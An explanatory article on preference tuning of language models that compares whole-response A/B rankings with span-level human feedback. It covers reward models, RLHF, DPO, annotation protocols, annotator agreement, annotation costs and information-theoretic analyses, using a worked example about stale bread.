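# Span-level human feedback and whole-response A/B rankings in preference tuning of language models

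## How preference tuning uses human judgements

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By then the model can already continue a text plausibly, because it has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further to produce answers people prefer, usually based on the judgements of paid annotators. In an A/B ranking, an annotator reads two whole responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A less common method, span-level feedback, has the annotator highlight the passages they like or dislike and give a reason for each.

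Developers rely on human judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on preference tuning.

### Two responses to one prompt

A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so running it twice on one prompt gives two different responses. Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale, and how can I keep a loaf fresh for longer?" and the model produces these:

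| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bread goes stale mainly because its starch slowly recrystallises after baking, which makes the crumb firm. | Bread starts to go stale within hours of leaving the oven. |
| 2 | A bread box keeps the crust crisp for a day or two. | People have baked bread for thousands of years, and many cultures treasure it. |
| 3 | Put the loaf in the fridge, because the cold slows staling. | Slice the loaf, freeze what you will not eat within two days, and toast the slices from frozen. |
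| 4 | A few minutes in a hot oven will soften a stale loaf for a while. | Keep the rest in a closed bag at room temperature. |
| 5 | Throw the loaf away if you see mould. | Home-made bread usually goes stale sooner than shop bread. |

Sentence A1 explains the cause correctly, but A3 is wrong because bread goes stale faster in a fridge than on the counter. The freezing advice in B3 is the most useful tip in either response, while B2 is padding. An annotator might well rank B first because bad advice does more harm than padding. Another might choose A because only A answers the "why". *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025) points out that one response is rarely better than the other in every respect, which makes such rankings hard to give and noisy.

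If the annotator picks B, the prompt, the winner B and the loser A form a preference pair, the basic unit of training data. Some developers collect a finer judgement, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that they generally reduce it to a plain win or loss before training. The win is also only relative, so if both responses had recommended the fridge, one of them would still have won.

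### Fitting a reward model

The older way to use preference pairs comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed the better behaviour. They used the choices to fit a function that gives any behaviour a numerical reward. They then improved the behaviour with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error towards a higher reward.

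To get from choices to numbers they assumed the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians had used for paired comparisons since 1952. For language models it reads

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the same prompt, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The rewards of the two responses are $r_1$ and $r_2$, where a reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for how good response $y$ is as a reply to prompt $x$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ simplifies the formula to $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. If B has reward 1.2 and A has 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula predicts that people choose B about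 69% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

A reward model is a network trained to compute $r$. Its training loss on one preference pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. (All logarithms here are natural.) With the rewards above, the loss on the bread pair is 0.37. If the two rewards were swapped, the loss would be 1.17, and training would adjust them more strongly.

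The best-known application to language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the team ran reinforcement learning against the reward model on 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. People preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

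The last step needs a restraint. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and a language model that drifts far from them can collect high scores for bad text. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of it from before preference tuning. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the responses $\pi_\theta$ gives to them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

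### Training directly on the pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible model, $\pi^*$, takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

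$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The prompt is the same throughout, so the formula leaves it out. The term $Z$ makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation round to express the reward through the model, as $r(y) = \beta\,(\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

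$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l))\big)\right]$$

The average is now over the preference pairs in the dataset. The term $\Delta(y)$ is $\log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the log-probability of the entire response $y$ under the model being trained minus its log-probability under a frozen copy of that model. A positive $\Delta$ means that training has made the response more likely.

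For the bread pair, suppose the reference model gives B a log-probability of −80 and A one of −72. After some training, the model gives B −75 and A −80, so $\Delta$ is −75 − (−80) = 5 for B and −80 − (−72) = −8 for A. With $\beta$ = 0.1, one of the values that Rafailov and colleagues tried, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (5 − (−8)) = 1.3. $\sigma(1.3)$ is 0.786, so the loss is −log 0.786, or 0.24. Before training, $\Delta$ was 0 for both responses, so the quantity inside $\sigma$ was 0 and the loss was −log 0.5, or 0.69.

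Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is larger when the model orders the pair worse. Its weight, one minus the value of $\sigma$, has dropped in this example from 0.5 to about 0.21. The loss depends only on the gap, so it would also be 0.24 if B had fallen to −85 and A to −90, even though the preferred response would have become less likely than before. This problem is worst when the winner and loser are nearly the same text.

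DPO made preference tuning much easier to try, and open models still use it, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 in 2025. In *Lecture 6* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods that can reach better results. In most popular open datasets for DPO, an LLM judge now picks the preferred response instead of a human annotator.

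### The credit assignment problem

Whichever method a developer uses, the training data for the bread prompt records only that the annotator preferred B to A, not that the fridge advice in A3 was the reason.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. When DPO raises the total for B, it pushes up every token in B, including the padding in B2. When it lowers the total for A, it pushes down the correct explanation in A1 along with the bad advice. RLHF has a similar problem. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up as giving the reward at the last token and zero at every token before it, so the learning algorithm has to determine which earlier choices led to the reward.

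Credit assignment means working out which parts of a response led raters to prefer or reject it. This gets harder as responses get longer, because more sentences could have decided the ranking. Two 300-word responses contain perhaps thirty sentences between them.

Whole-response labels don't mark which sentences are good or bad, but enough data can partly make up for this. Padding turns up in winners and losers alike, so over thousands of pairs the pushes for and against it tend to cancel, while false advice should turn up more often in losers. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argues that because each token receives its own gradient (its own direction and size of adjustment), the optimiser can identify which tokens matter most. That seems too strong a claim for a single pair. Even though the gradients differ from token to token, the label pushes the whole preferred response up and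 the whole rejected one down, and separating the good sentences from the bad requires other pairs.

Another remedy is to divide the response's score among its parts by calculation, without asking the annotator for more. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) caution that when the only human signal is a noisy verdict on the whole response, dividing it too finely can amplify the noise and make training unstable. People judge claims, tone and whether the response followed an instruction, usually at about the level of a sentence, and a single token often means little. Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first and allows only limited adjustment within each one. This argument is weaker when a person has marked the sentence, because an algorithm no longer has to infer which sentence deserves the credit.

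### Span marks and reason labels

A span mark is a passage an annotator has highlighted as liked or disliked. A reason label is the category or short comment the annotator attaches to the mark to explain why.

Span-level feedback is older than chatbots. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Besides the correct category, they gave it the words and phrases an annotator had highlighted to justify that category. They called these highlights rationales and presented them as a way to ease the credit assignment problem, since a learner would otherwise need a lot of data to find out which features of a review mattered.

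One study trained a program to classify reviews in which people had highlighted phrases. It made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the program to be more confident about the original than about the copy by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The highlights could not replace the rest of the text, since a program trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed. The task was far simpler than answering an open question, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much highlights would help chatbots. Still, a review and its edited copy are much like a preference pair built around a single fault.

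Eisner is also an author of the 2025 study by CH-Wang and colleagues, which brings highlighting to preference tuning. Its annotators marked spans in pairs of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and ticked reasons from a list of 20 for liked spans and 19 for disliked ones. On the bread responses, with reasons in the style of that list, an annotator's marks might look like this:

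| Span | Mark | Reason label |
|---|---|---|
| A1, the whole sentence | liked | explains a concept |
| A3, "because the cold slows staling" | disliked | factually wrong |
| B2, the whole sentence | disliked | off-topic |
| B3, the whole sentence | liked | directly answers the question |

A developer with this table knows not to penalize A1 just because A lost, or reward B2 just because B won. The reason labels also show that, of the two disliked spans, A3 needs correcting and B2 can be deleted.

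Annotators cannot highlight missing text. Response B never explains why bread goes stale, and the best an annotator can do is mark a nearby sentence, such as B1, as incomplete. Wu and colleagues, whose annotators highlighted errors by type, treated missing information as a fault of the whole response, while they tied factual errors to a sentence and irrelevant or repetitive text to part of one. The four marks also do not show which response is better overall. Each response has one liked and one disliked span, and only the ranking records that, for this annotator, the fridge advice outweighed the padding. CH-Wang and colleagues had their annotators give both marks and a ranking.

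## Collecting A/B rankings and span marks

The designer of an A/B ranking or span-marking task has to decide how many responses to show, how long a highlight should be, and which explanations to offer.

### Marks and a ranking on the same pair

CH-Wang and colleagues wanted responses long enough for a reader to like one part and dislike another, so they had a chatbot answer questions using a document, as a search assistant does. The documents were Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers. For each document, GPT-4.1 wrote five demanding queries that a user might ask. One, based on a Yelp review, was a request for a staff training programme that would balance sass with professionalism. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered each query twice, with the document in its prompt.

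Before the main round, the team needed a list of reasons to offer annotators. In a pilot, three people marked 100 responses to 50 queries and explained each mark in a phrase or sentence of their own. The team grouped these explanations by theme to produce the two lists of reasons, which in shortened form are:

| Mark | Group | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | Usefulness | answers the question directly; leads up to the answer; helps general understanding; gives a recap |
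| Liked | Origin of the information | draws on the document; restates the query; comes from the assistant itself |
| Liked | Contribution | useful fact; sensible conclusion; assesses how reliable the information is; suggests possibilities; explains a concept; offers an opinion; corrects or clarifies the question; flags a caveat; admits uncertainty |
| Liked | Craft and style | attends to the details of the query; well written; well organised; engaging |
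| Disliked | Content | factually wrong; weak opinion or advice; adds nothing useful; off-topic; toxic or offensive |
| Disliked | Sourcing | credits the wrong source; misrepresents the source |
| Disliked | Craft and style | too many options at once; confusing; repetitive; wordy; wrong tone |
| Disliked | Other issues | generic or incomplete; misunderstands the question; ignores instructions; one-sided; lacks depth; copies the source without insight; annotator simply disagrees |

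Annotators could also tick "other" and write their own reason. Some of these reasons are far more useful than others for repairing the text. "Credits the wrong source" identifies a specific fault, whereas simple disagreement adds almost nothing to the mark.

Four new annotators then compared pairs of responses. For each pair, they first read the query, imagined that they had asked it, and thought about what a good answer would contain. They skimmed the document and read both responses carefully. They dragged the cursor over spans to mark them, in green for liked or red for disliked, and ticked every reason that applied in a window that opened for each span. After marking both responses, they ticked reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole. Finally, they made the A/B choice and wrote a short explanation. The guidelines allowed ties only in exceptional cases.

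CH-Wang and colleagues set no minimum or maximum length for a span. They told annotators to imagine drawing another person's attention to what they liked or disliked, and to highlight whatever would let that person check it fastest. On the bread responses, an annotator following this advice might highlight only "because the cold slows staling" in A3. In practice the marks were much longer. The 1,448 marks covered about 115,000 words, or about 79 words each, so a mark narrows down where the fault lies but doesn't pinpoint it.

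Marks could also overlap. The guidelines encouraged annotators who liked a passage's content but disliked its style to record both by highlighting the same words twice. For instance, an annotator could like the explanation of staling in sentence A1 but dislike the word "recrystallises".

The finished dataset covers 277 responses, with 1,303 disliked spans (4.7 per response) and 145 liked ones (0.5 per response). Annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per mark. The number of dislikes per response varied little by document type, from 4.5 for research papers to 5.0 for Wikipedia pages. The shortage of likes did little harm to the team's method, which rewrites disliked spans and leaves liked ones alone, but it leaves little data for anyone who wants to reward good passages.

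### Marks by type of error

Wu and colleagues had collected span marks two years earlier, in a narrower task. Their model, Google's small T5-large, answered factual questions from a few Wikipedia passages. The human-written reference answers averaged about 65 words. The team recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, reviewed about 70 attempts at a five-question test, and kept 15 workers.

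Each worker saw the question, the passages, the reference answer and one response to mark. Workers looked only for errors, so this dataset has no liked spans. They could label a faulty span as irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or impossible to verify from them. The team later merged the first three labels into one category and the last two into another, and added a third for missing information. Each category had its own unit of text, and the smallest was the sub-sentence, a stretch between commas or semicolons.

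The marking rules were much stricter than those of the later study. Workers kept each span as short as possible, with one piece of information and one label, and spans could not overlap. If a passage was both irrelevant and false, they marked it as irrelevant and did not check the fact. They then rewrote the response to fix everything they had marked, changing as little as possible. On the bread responses, a worker following these rules would mark the false claim in A3, mark B2 as irrelevant and record that response B omits the cause of staling. The worker would not record the useful freezing tip in B3.

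Of the spans that workers marked, 76% were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and 24% contained factual errors. Workers judged 75% of the responses incomplete.

Wu and colleagues also had the same workers give A/B rankings, to compare the two kinds of training data. For each question the model wrote four responses, and the worker picked the better one in each of the six possible pairs or called a tie. The team told workers to base each choice on all the errors they could find, without marking any, so the rankings don't record where the errors were.

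### How far annotators agree

All four of the annotators in the 2025 study judged a shared set of 100 items. On the A/B rankings their agreement came to a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, which CH-Wang and colleagues call moderate. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If annotators almost never call a tie and choose A and B about equally often, $p_e$ is about 0.5. A kappa of 0.47 then means $p_o$ is about 0.735, so two annotators pick different winners for roughly one pair in four.

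Crowdworkers often agree less than that. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people ranked 1,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, with three people ranking each pair. Agreement was 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 0 also means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

People also sometimes change their own rankings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the results suggest that much of the noise in close rankings comes from unsteady judgement rather than lasting differences in taste.

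One explanation is that a ranking forces people to weigh unlike things against each other, as with the two bread responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes how annotators who face responses with both strengths and weaknesses judge by whichever aspect stands out. It also lists forced choices among the practices that hide genuine uncertainty. If so, the near-ban on ties in the 2025 guidelines probably turned some arbitrary choices into labels that look confident.

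The four annotators had negligible agreement about exact spans and the reasons for marking them. Exact matching is a strict test, because two annotators can find the same mistake without highlighting any of the same words. In A3, for example, one might highlight "Put the loaf in the fridge" and another "because the cold slows staling".

Wu and colleagues measured agreement more leniently. Two workers marked each of 300 responses, and the exact boundaries of their marks matched poorly here too. But when the team compared only whether a passage contained an error, the workers agreed on 83% of sub-sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and on 92% of sentences for factual errors. They agreed on whether the response was complete in 85% of cases.

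These are raw percentages, and many of the matches would occur by chance. With 75% of responses incomplete, two workers labelling at random in that proportion would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Roughly half of the sub-sentences in the training data contained an error, so 83% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. Both kappas are approximate because they use error rates from the full dataset, but they are higher than the 0.47 for rankings in the later study.

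The comparison does not show that marks are more reliable than rankings in general, because the annotators had different tasks. The 2023 workers had passages to check facts against, a reference answer and precise definitions of each error, while the 2025 annotators judged proposals and opinions, which have no reference answer. A fairer comparison is within the 2023 study, where the same workers agreed more on each type of error than on which of two responses was better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the more concrete definitions of the error types.

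CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of overlap between their annotators' marks does not indicate real disagreement. The annotators were not asked to label every good and bad feature, so each may have left out marks they would have accepted as reasonable. The team treats the variation as information about the range of human preferences. Their explanation is plausible, but the agreement figures cannot confirm it, because carelessness would produce the same pattern. A direct test would be to show each annotator the others' marks and ask whether they accept them.

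### What an unmarked sentence means

If annotators leave out marks they would endorse, an unmarked sentence can't be treated as approved during training. It may be fine, or the annotator may have disliked other sentences more, missed a fault or never read that far.

Annotators skip text. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text until the participant moved the mouse over it, so they could record what each person read. Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more towards the end, especially in the response they went on to reject. On average they lingered on only 55% of the words in a response. Part of that gap is harmless, since readers normally skip words such as "the", and reading through a small moving window is tiring. Highlighting may also make people read more carefully than ranking alone. Even so, a lack of marked problems in the second half of a long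 response is weak evidence that the second half is good.

Annotators also miss faults in text that they do read. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in competing translations of the same text. When two translations shared an error and the annotators saw them separately, they treated the error the same way in both only 26.8% of the time for Chinese to English and 45.1% for English to German. Many errors were therefore marked in one translation but not in the other.

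Annotators vary widely in how much they mark. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups that used the same error scheme on the same English-to-German translations. One group averaged 0.53 marks per passage and the other 3.37, so a passage the first group left unmarked might have had several marks from the second.

Clear instructions make unmarked text easier to interpret. Wu and colleagues told workers to look for every error, so the team could reasonably treat a sentence with no marks as correct. When training the model that detects factual errors, they left out sentences marked only for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, because workers had not checked the facts in those spans. In the 2025 study, the guidelines gave no number of marks to aim for, which makes it riskier to treat unmarked text as approved.

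Annotators cannot highlight text that is missing, but omissions are easier to record when another text shows what should be there. Wu and colleagues had workers select the sentences in the Wikipedia passages whose content was missing from the response, and mark whether each held part of the answer or only supporting detail. Kocmi and colleagues added a special tag to each translation for annotators to highlight when the translation left out part of the original.

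A question like the one about bread comes with no such text, so the annotator has to work out what a full answer would contain to notice what is missing. That is presumably why the 2025 guidelines told annotators to think about a good answer before reading. Annotators who found a gap could comment on the response as a whole. An annotator who instead marks a nearby sentence in red may be marking text that has nothing wrong with it.

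### Time, money and a ten-hour budget

In the 2025 study, annotators took 455 seconds per pair to mark both responses and then rank them, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for ranking alone. CH-Wang and colleagues removed outliers before calculating these times to limit the effect of breaks and distractions.

The added time comes to only three or four seconds per mark, since a pair of responses carried about ten marks and forty ticked reasons. Dragging a cursor over a paragraph and picking four reasons from a list of nearly twenty takes longer than that. Much of the marking must therefore have replaced work that annotators otherwise do in their heads. CH-Wang and colleagues give this explanation, saying that the queries were hard and the responses long, so annotators had to read closely and reason about their preferences to rank the responses at all.

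The overhead is likely to be larger where reading takes less time. Song and colleagues' estimates imply that marking the errors in two translations costs about 50% more than ranking them. Their texts were short, averaging 32 words for one language pair and 72 for the other. An annotator can read such a text in seconds, so highlighting makes up a much larger share of the work.

In the 2023 study, workers spent about six minutes per question on either task and earned about $16.50 an hour. In those six minutes, a worker produced either six A/B rankings or one marked and corrected response. Writing a full answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

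With the timings from the 2025 study, annotators can complete about 86 rankings in ten hours (36,000 seconds), or both mark and rank 79 pairs. A language model can then fix the disliked spans one at a time, and the versions before and after each fix form a stepwise preference pair. At 4.7 disliked spans per response, a marked pair of responses yields 9.4 stepwise pairs. The last column of the table shows the results if marking adds 50% to the time instead of 9%.

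| Ten hours of annotation | Ranking only | Marks and ranking, 9% slower | Marks and ranking, 50% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per item | 419 | 455 | 629 |
| Items finished | 86 | 79 | 57 |
| A/B rankings | 86 | 79 | 57 |
| Stepwise pairs | 0 | about 740 | about 540 |

By this count, the marks seem well worth collecting. Collecting them means seven fewer rankings but about 740 extra pairs, or about 540 in the pessimistic column. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their protocol is more than nine times faster per pair, but they caution against simply counting pairs, since some types may be more useful for training than others.

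That caution is justified because the 740 stepwise pairs come from only 158 responses to 79 prompts, and the two texts in each pair are identical except for one edit. They therefore provide far less variety than 740 separate comparisons would. The annotator also never saw the edited version, so the label on a stepwise pair depends on the assumption that the model's edit was an improvement, whereas a person compared both texts in an A/B pair. The number of stepwise pairs also depends on how people highlight. An annotator who marks five weak sentences one by one creates five pairs, while one with the same opinion who marks the whole paragraph creates only one.

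The count can also favor rankings, as it does in the 2023 study. At six minutes per question, ten hours cover 100 questions, which yield 600 A/B rankings or 100 marked and corrected responses. But the 600 rankings come from only 400 responses, and some follow from others, because a worker who prefers the first response to the second and the second to the third will normally prefer the first to the third. It is sounder to compare models trained on the same number of hours of each kind of annotation.

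### Design choices

Whether annotators see one response or two affects both quality and cost. CH-Wang and colleagues wonder whether their annotators needed to compare two responses at all, or whether the ranking served mainly to make them read carefully. Evidence from translation favours showing more than one. When Song and colleagues put two translations side by side, annotators treated shared errors consistently 67.5% of the time for Chinese to English and 78.7% for English to German, well above the rates for separate viewing. Annotators also agreed more about which translation was better when they marked errors side by side than when they only ranked the translations, but the gain was negligible for Chinese to English (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 against 0.24, compared with 0.36 against 0.24 for English to German), so the benefit to rankings is uncertain.

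Showing several responses can also save time, because the annotator reads the source only once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in one, two, three or four translations per screen. The time per passage fell from 77.8 seconds with one translation to 53.7 seconds with three, and different annotators' scores moved closer together. The annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so the time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. This is the relevant saving for a developer who collects marks as training data.

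*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for language-model annotators. Scores that a model gave to one response at a time produced better training data than scores it gave to two together, and detailed guidelines made the results worse. The team suggests that judging two responses at once overloads the model. This is weak evidence about human annotators, so it is a reason to test each set-up separately for people and for models.

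Annotators can highlight text freely or choose among fixed segments. Free highlighting lets them single out one wrong word, but different annotators mark different boundaries. Wu and colleagues collected free spans and then converted them to sub-sentences and sentences, the levels at which their workers' marks agreed. The conversion loses some precision, because a whole sentence is marked false if one clause is. It would also be awkward to apply to the 2025 data, where annotators could like and dislike the same words and the average mark was long enough to cover several sentences.

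Software can also cut the text into segments before the annotator sees it. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface in which GPT-4 splits each response into short claims, each with one piece of information. The interface fades the less relevant claims and draws links between matching claims in the two responses. In a trial, 160 people each made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Their choices matched the preferences in an existing dataset 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one, but each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface. The gain is modest, and the dataset is not a very reliable benchmark because each of its preferences came from a single annotator. The participants only ranked the responses, but people could also mark such claims as segments.

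Whether to collect reasons depends on how the marks will be used. If they serve only to score a text, annotators may not need to label types of error. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark each error as minor or major, with no further category, and then score the passage. This method ranked 13 sets of translations as reliably as the full error scheme, took less time, and did not need specialists. If a language model will rewrite the span, the mark needs to come with a reason. Given only a red mark on the fridge advice, a model might shorten the sentence or soften its tone and leave the mistake in place. CH-Wang and colleagues mention the option of dropping reasons and having the model infer them, but they did not test it.

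Annotators can also give reasons without attaching them to a span. *Command A* (2025), a report on a Cohere model, describes a simpler routine for comparing models. Annotators score each response from 1 to 5, may tag common types of failure, and then state a preference on a five-point scale. The tags identify the type of failure but not where it occurs in the response.

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, had annotators watch replays of their own sessions and explain their choices aloud. The team then asked language models to predict each annotator's later choices from a few earlier ones. Adding the spoken explanations improved the predictions most, though the explanations took more effort to collect. Adding logs of how the annotator had moved through the screen often made the predictions worse.

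Capping the number of marks would save time and stop a few prolific annotators from dominating the data. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest asking only for the one or two spans that people feel most strongly about, and their training results provide some evidence that one per response may be enough. With one disliked span per response, the 79 marked items in the budget would yield 158 stepwise pairs instead of 740, and annotators might finish more items in the same ten hours. But an unmarked sentence would mean even less than it does now, because annotators who had used up their marks would knowingly leave other faults unmarked.

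CH-Wang and colleagues propose that users could highlight passages in the answers they receive, as a more detailed version of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users know what they wanted to find out, so they can notice an omission more easily than the paid 2025 annotators, who had to imagine that they had asked a question that GPT-4.1 invented. But users have little reason to read to the end or mark every fault, so a developer would have to treat most of the unmarked text as unjudged.

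## How much each kind of label tells the learner

Counting preference pairs, as in the ten-hour budget, gives only a rough idea of how much a learner gains from an hour of annotation. A better unit is the bit from information theory, which is the amount learned from a yes/no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. CH-Wang and colleagues describe an A/B ranking as one-bit feedback, but one bit is the most a ranking can carry, and many carry less.

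### Counting bits

If an answer is yes with probability $p$, learning it yields on average

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 when $p$ = 0.5 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes predictable. Suppose responses A and B are equally likely to be the better one. An annotator who always picks correctly supplies 1 bit per ranking. If the annotator is right only 80% of the time, the learner is still 20% unsure after seeing the label. That leftover uncertainty amounts to $h(0.2)$ = 0.72 bits, so the ranking has supplied only 0.28. An error rate of this size is realistic. Two annotators who each picked the better response 84% of the time, independently of each other, would agree on about 73% of pairs, roughly the rate in the 2025 study.

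If a response has five sentences and the annotator dislikes each with probability 0.2, the verdict on one sentence gives the learner $h(0.2)$ = 0.72 bits, so five verdicts give 3.6 bits. This total holds if the annotator judged every sentence and made no mistakes, a dislike of one sentence reveals nothing about the others, and the learner could not already guess which sentences were bad. The table shows how far the total falls when one of these conditions fails.

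| Label | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A/B ranking | always right | 1 |
| A/B ranking | right 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Marks on five sentences | independent and always right | 3.6 |
| Marks on five sentences | annotator misses half the bad sentences | 1.3 |
| Marks on five sentences | each verdict wrong 20% of the time | 0.9 |
| Marks on five sentences | sentences are all bad or all fine | 0.72 |

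The marks supply more information than the noisy ranking in every row, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 3.6 and 0.28 bits. The marks would supply only 0.18 bits, less than the ranking, if the sentences were all bad or all fine and the annotator misjudged them all together 20% of the time.

A free highlight could in principle carry far more information than an A/B ranking. A response of 300 words contains 45,150 possible spans, so the position of one highlight could carry up to 15.5 bits. Choosing one of 19 reasons for it could add up to 4.2 more. But annotators rarely choose the same boundaries or reasons, so many of those bits probably reflect one person's highlighting habits.

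Some bits are also more useful than others. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice (2020)*, a paper on how robots can learn what people want, proposes asking for the type of feedback that is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the person's reward function. In its experiment, demonstrations provided a lot of information at first and then almost none, while comparisons provided it more slowly but gave more in the end. By that standard, a mark on a sentence is valuable only if it helps predict what people will think of other responses.

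### Yes/no labels on segments

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses how fast a learner improves as labels accumulate, which the number of bits in each label does not show. The learner acts in episodes of $H$ steps. At each step it observes a state, chooses an action and earns a hidden reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. For a language model, an episode would be a response and a step would be a token or a sentence.

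Du and colleagues cut each episode into $m$ equal segments and give the learner one signal per segment. With yes/no feedback, the signal is a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(R)$, where $R$ is the total reward in the segment. With summed scores, it is $R$ plus random noise. The learner gets one label for the whole episode when $m = 1$ and one per step when $m = H$.

They measure learning by regret, the total reward lost over $K$ episodes by not acting optimally from the start:

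$$\mathcal{R}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\right)$$

Here $V^*$ is the average reward per episode of the best policy, and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the average for the policy the learner used in episode $k$. If the best policy averages 6 and the learner's averages 4, the episode adds 2 to the regret.

For yes/no feedback, Du and colleagues designed an algorithm whose regret is at most $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$ times $\sqrt{K}$ and less important factors, where $H r_{\max}$ is the largest total reward an episode can earn. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the exponential, because on hard enough problems and for large enough $K$, regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{mK}$ times an exponential whose exponent comes arbitrarily close to $H r_{\max}/2m$.

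The table takes episodes of 20 steps with $r_{\max}$ = 0.5, so $H r_{\max}$ = 10.

| Segments $m$ | Largest reward in a segment | $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$ | Same, times $\sqrt{m}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 5 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.7 |

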